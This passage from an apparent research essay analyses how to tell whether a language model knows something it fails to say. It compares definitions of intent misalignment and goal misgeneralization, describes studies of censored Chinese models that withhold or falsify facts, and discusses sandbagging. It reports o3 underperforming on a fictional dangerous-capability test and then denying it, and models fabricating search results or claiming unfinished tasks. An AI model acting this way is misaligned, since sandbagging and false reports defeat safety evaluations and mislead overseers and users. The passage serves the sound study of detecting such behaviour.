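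Even a perfect score would show only that, after finetuning, the model can tell what users want. It might be able to detect an instruction and to write correct code without the first ability influencing the second. The Codex definition counts such a model as misaligned.

### Intent in a text predictor

This makes "intent" an odd word for the definition. Chen and colleagues conceded that it is unclear how far a language model has intentions, or what they would be. Their conditions refer only to what the model outputs and what it could output, so a verdict of intent misalignment doesn't imply that the model intends anything. For example, a text predictor that continues a list of popular myths with another myth can meet all three conditions.

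*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) keeps the emphasis on behaviour and makes the definitions more precise. It counts a model as capable of a task in a given setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, that behaviour can be viewed as carrying out the corresponding task. The model doesn't need to represent the goal internally or desire to pursue it.

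Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is still capable of what its designers intended, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. If the model lacks the capability, Shah and colleagues call it a capability failure instead.

The phrase "in a given setting" in the definition fixes a gap in the argument about Codex. Writing good code after good examples shows capability in one setting, but the definition requires quick tuning in the setting where the model fails. For M1, this means light finetuning on other questions of type A, and success at B can't replace it.

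The requirement that the model have another goal is also useful because we can use it to predict what kind of errors the model will make. If M1 imitates a weak pupil, it should make more errors on 7 + 8 than on 2 + 2, as a pupil would, whereas errors scattered at random would not fit any particular goal.

One of their examples closely resembles an overfitted M1. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten sample conversations in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown letters before evaluating an expression. When it was then asked for 6 + 2, it tended to ask a redundant question, such as "What's 6?", before giving the answer. Gopher could do the sum, so its behaviour was consistent with a goal of asking at least one question before answering. By the same reasoning, an M1 that writes three digits in answer to 7 + 8 has a misgeneralized goal if a little tuning corrects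 it. That label is correct, but it doesn't imply that the model is hiding something.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced the distinction between the two kinds of failure for game-playing agents, warns that it is hard to draw in supervised learning, the kind of training used in ordinary finetuning. An agent that runs skilfully past the coin it should collect is visibly competent at something else, but a wrong one-word answer shows very little competence of any kind.

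### Is the fault in M or in M1?

Finetuning may have created the gap between M1's scores on A and B, so the gap alone is evidence only about M1. Judging M, the model before finetuning, also requires comparing scores from before and after finetuning, and controls to check whether finetuning taught M1 the answers. If the score on A is the same before and after, M may have had the same fault as M1, or it may not have known the answers at all.

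Whether M or the finetuned model, M1, matters more depends on who is asking. A company that sells M1 to the public should care about its faults whether they came from M or from the finetuning. A safety researcher who finetuned M only to examine it wants to know about M, so a fault that exists only in M1 is a side effect of the examination.

### Knowledge that developers want withheld

The Codex conditions for intent misalignment consider only the user's wishes. If someone asks a chat assistant for instructions to make a nerve agent, and the model could give them and can tell that the user wants them, then refusing meets the conditions. Yet the model is doing what its developer trained it to do and what most people would want. Shah and colleagues instead treat giving harmful information as the failure. They list InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, as a model that was meant to be helpful,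 truthful and harmless but was informative even when that was harmful.

Anyone who calls the gap misalignment has to specify whose wishes the model fails to meet. In political censorship, for example, a user has a legitimate interest in the truth, but the developer may still want the model to withhold it.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) questioned models from Chinese companies about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They wrote 960 questions with another model's help, kept those that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and tested on 90 of them. An uncensored model supplied more than 1,500 facts to accompany the questions, and a different model checked them. Qwen3 sometimes refused and often made false claims, but it occasionally answered truthfully, which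 suggests that it had the knowledge.

Finetuning gave stronger evidence. Casademunt and colleagues trained the models to be honest using data that covered none of the censored subjects, then pooled ten answers to each sensitive question. For a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the pooled answers contained 26% of the facts before this training and 73% after. The facts also did not come from text written by an uncensored Western model, since the training generally worked better when the censored models had written the data themselves.

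This is the kind of before-and-after comparison Barnes wanted, on a model that nobody had altered for the experiment. It suggests withholding rather than an access failure, because general honesty training restored many unrelated facts. The honesty training may not be the whole reason, since finetuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary chat exchanges, also made the answers more truthful, perhaps by undoing some of the earlier training. Finetuning on DeepSeek's answers to the same chat questions made the model less honest, so experimenters can also introduce dishonesty by choosing data carelessly.

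The censored models could also judge their own answers almost as accurately as an uncensored model could, if the prompt presented the answers as another model's work and asked whether they were accurate. If telling the truth is task A and judging is task B, this is a gap within one model that shows up without finetuning. This is slightly weaker evidence than the recovered facts, because a model can reject propaganda by its tone without knowing what happened.

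In some reasoning models, the omission can be seen by comparing the written reasoning with the final answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for DeepSeek-R1 on the 99 topics it censored most often. For nearly all the topics shown, the reasoning contained many more words relevant to the question than the answer did. If the model has just written down a fact, an access failure can't explain why the answer omits it. But reasoning is often longer than the answer, so these word counts should be compared with counts for harmless topics.

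Showing that a developer designed the withholding requires further evidence. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found that Qwen2.5's later training had changed its treatment of politically sensitive Chinese topics more than its treatment of any other group of topics. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such effect, so the change isn't a general result of turning a text predictor into an assistant. The paper still doesn't call the change deliberate, because comparing the two versions can't separate an intended effect of training from an accidental one.

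A model's country of origin doesn't settle the question either. *R1dacted* (2025) tested QwQ-32B, another Chinese reasoning model, on 10,030 prompts about subjects that DeepSeek-R1 censors and found only 13 clear refusals. That count may leave out false or evasive answers, which Qwen3 often gave.

If the developer intended the censorship, the model is aligned with the developer on this point but misaligned with the user who asked. After an open refusal, the user knows to look elsewhere, whereas a false statement leaves the user misinformed. A developer who wanted only silence might also object to the false statement.

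### Strategic underperformance

Claiming that a model is sandbagging, or strategically underperforming, is a stronger claim than saying it is intent misaligned, because it also concerns why the model does worse than it could. Neither the user nor the developer wants sandbagging, and it would undermine the tests developers use to decide whether a model is safe to release.

Most of the evidence on sandbagging comes from models that researchers trained to do it, such as Cedar and Oak. The important exception is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Cywiński and colleagues cite a case that Schoen and colleagues documented in 2025, in which o3 strategically underperformed on a fictional preparedness evaluation (a test for dangerous capabilities). o3 later denied this when asked.

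One documented case shows that a commercial model can behave like this without researchers having trained it to, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The evaluation was fictional, and a model might play along with a story in which scoring well has bad consequences. That would still count as underperformance, and a real test that resembled the story could trigger the same behaviour.

The denial matters because it rules out the easiest method of detection, which is to ask the model. By contrast, the coding agents in Sun and colleagues' experiments didn't volunteer the flaws in their code, but usually identified them when asked to review it. This fits a habit of copying the code around them much better than a strategy of concealment.

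Models also make false reports about their work, a related problem that people sometimes confuse with sandbagging. Casademunt and colleagues mention that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated a report of search results and that o3 claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't done. These are failures of honesty in more or less ordinary use, and they don't show a model lowering its score to influence a decision.

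Changing the stakes is a sharper test for sandbagging when they depend on a definite threshold. Suppose M1 can answer 90 of 100 questions and is told that any model scoring above 50% will be retrained. A score of 48% is suspicious, but an access failure could produce it by coincidence. The experimenter then raises the threshold to 70% and changes nothing else. If the score rises to 68%, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is about three times its standard error.

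If the experimenter has no other way to find out what M1 knows, the downstream-task test can supply the 90% figure in this example, but it can't show that M1 responds to the threshold.

### Which verdict does a result support?

The table assumes that B needs A. Without controls, the invented scores of 62% on one-digit sums and 90% on three-digit sums fit almost every row.

| Scores on A and B | What the controls show | Verdict |
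|---|---|---|
| M1 does B well, whatever its score on A | A comparison model that never had the knowledge does B equally well after the same finetuning | New learning, so no evidence that M knew A |
| M1 does B well and A badly | Clear wording and light finetuning on other questions of type A don't help, though a question closer to the original training text may | Access failure |
| M1 does B well and A badly | M did A better, or M1 does A well once the format is familiar | Robustness failure, caused by the finetuning if M did better |
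| M1 does B well and A badly | Light finetuning on unrelated material restores A, and there is independent evidence that the developer wanted the model to withhold it | Withholding by design, which is misalignment with the user only |
| M1 does B well and A badly | M1 can give the answer in the same setting and can tell that the user wants it, and the developer wants it given too | Intent misalignment of M1 |
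| M1 does better than M on held-out questions of type A | The comparison model doesn't improve, M could tell that the user wanted the right answer, and the developer wanted it given too | Intent misalignment of M |
| M1 does B well, and its score on A varies | The score on A follows the stated consequences of the test | Strategic underperformance |
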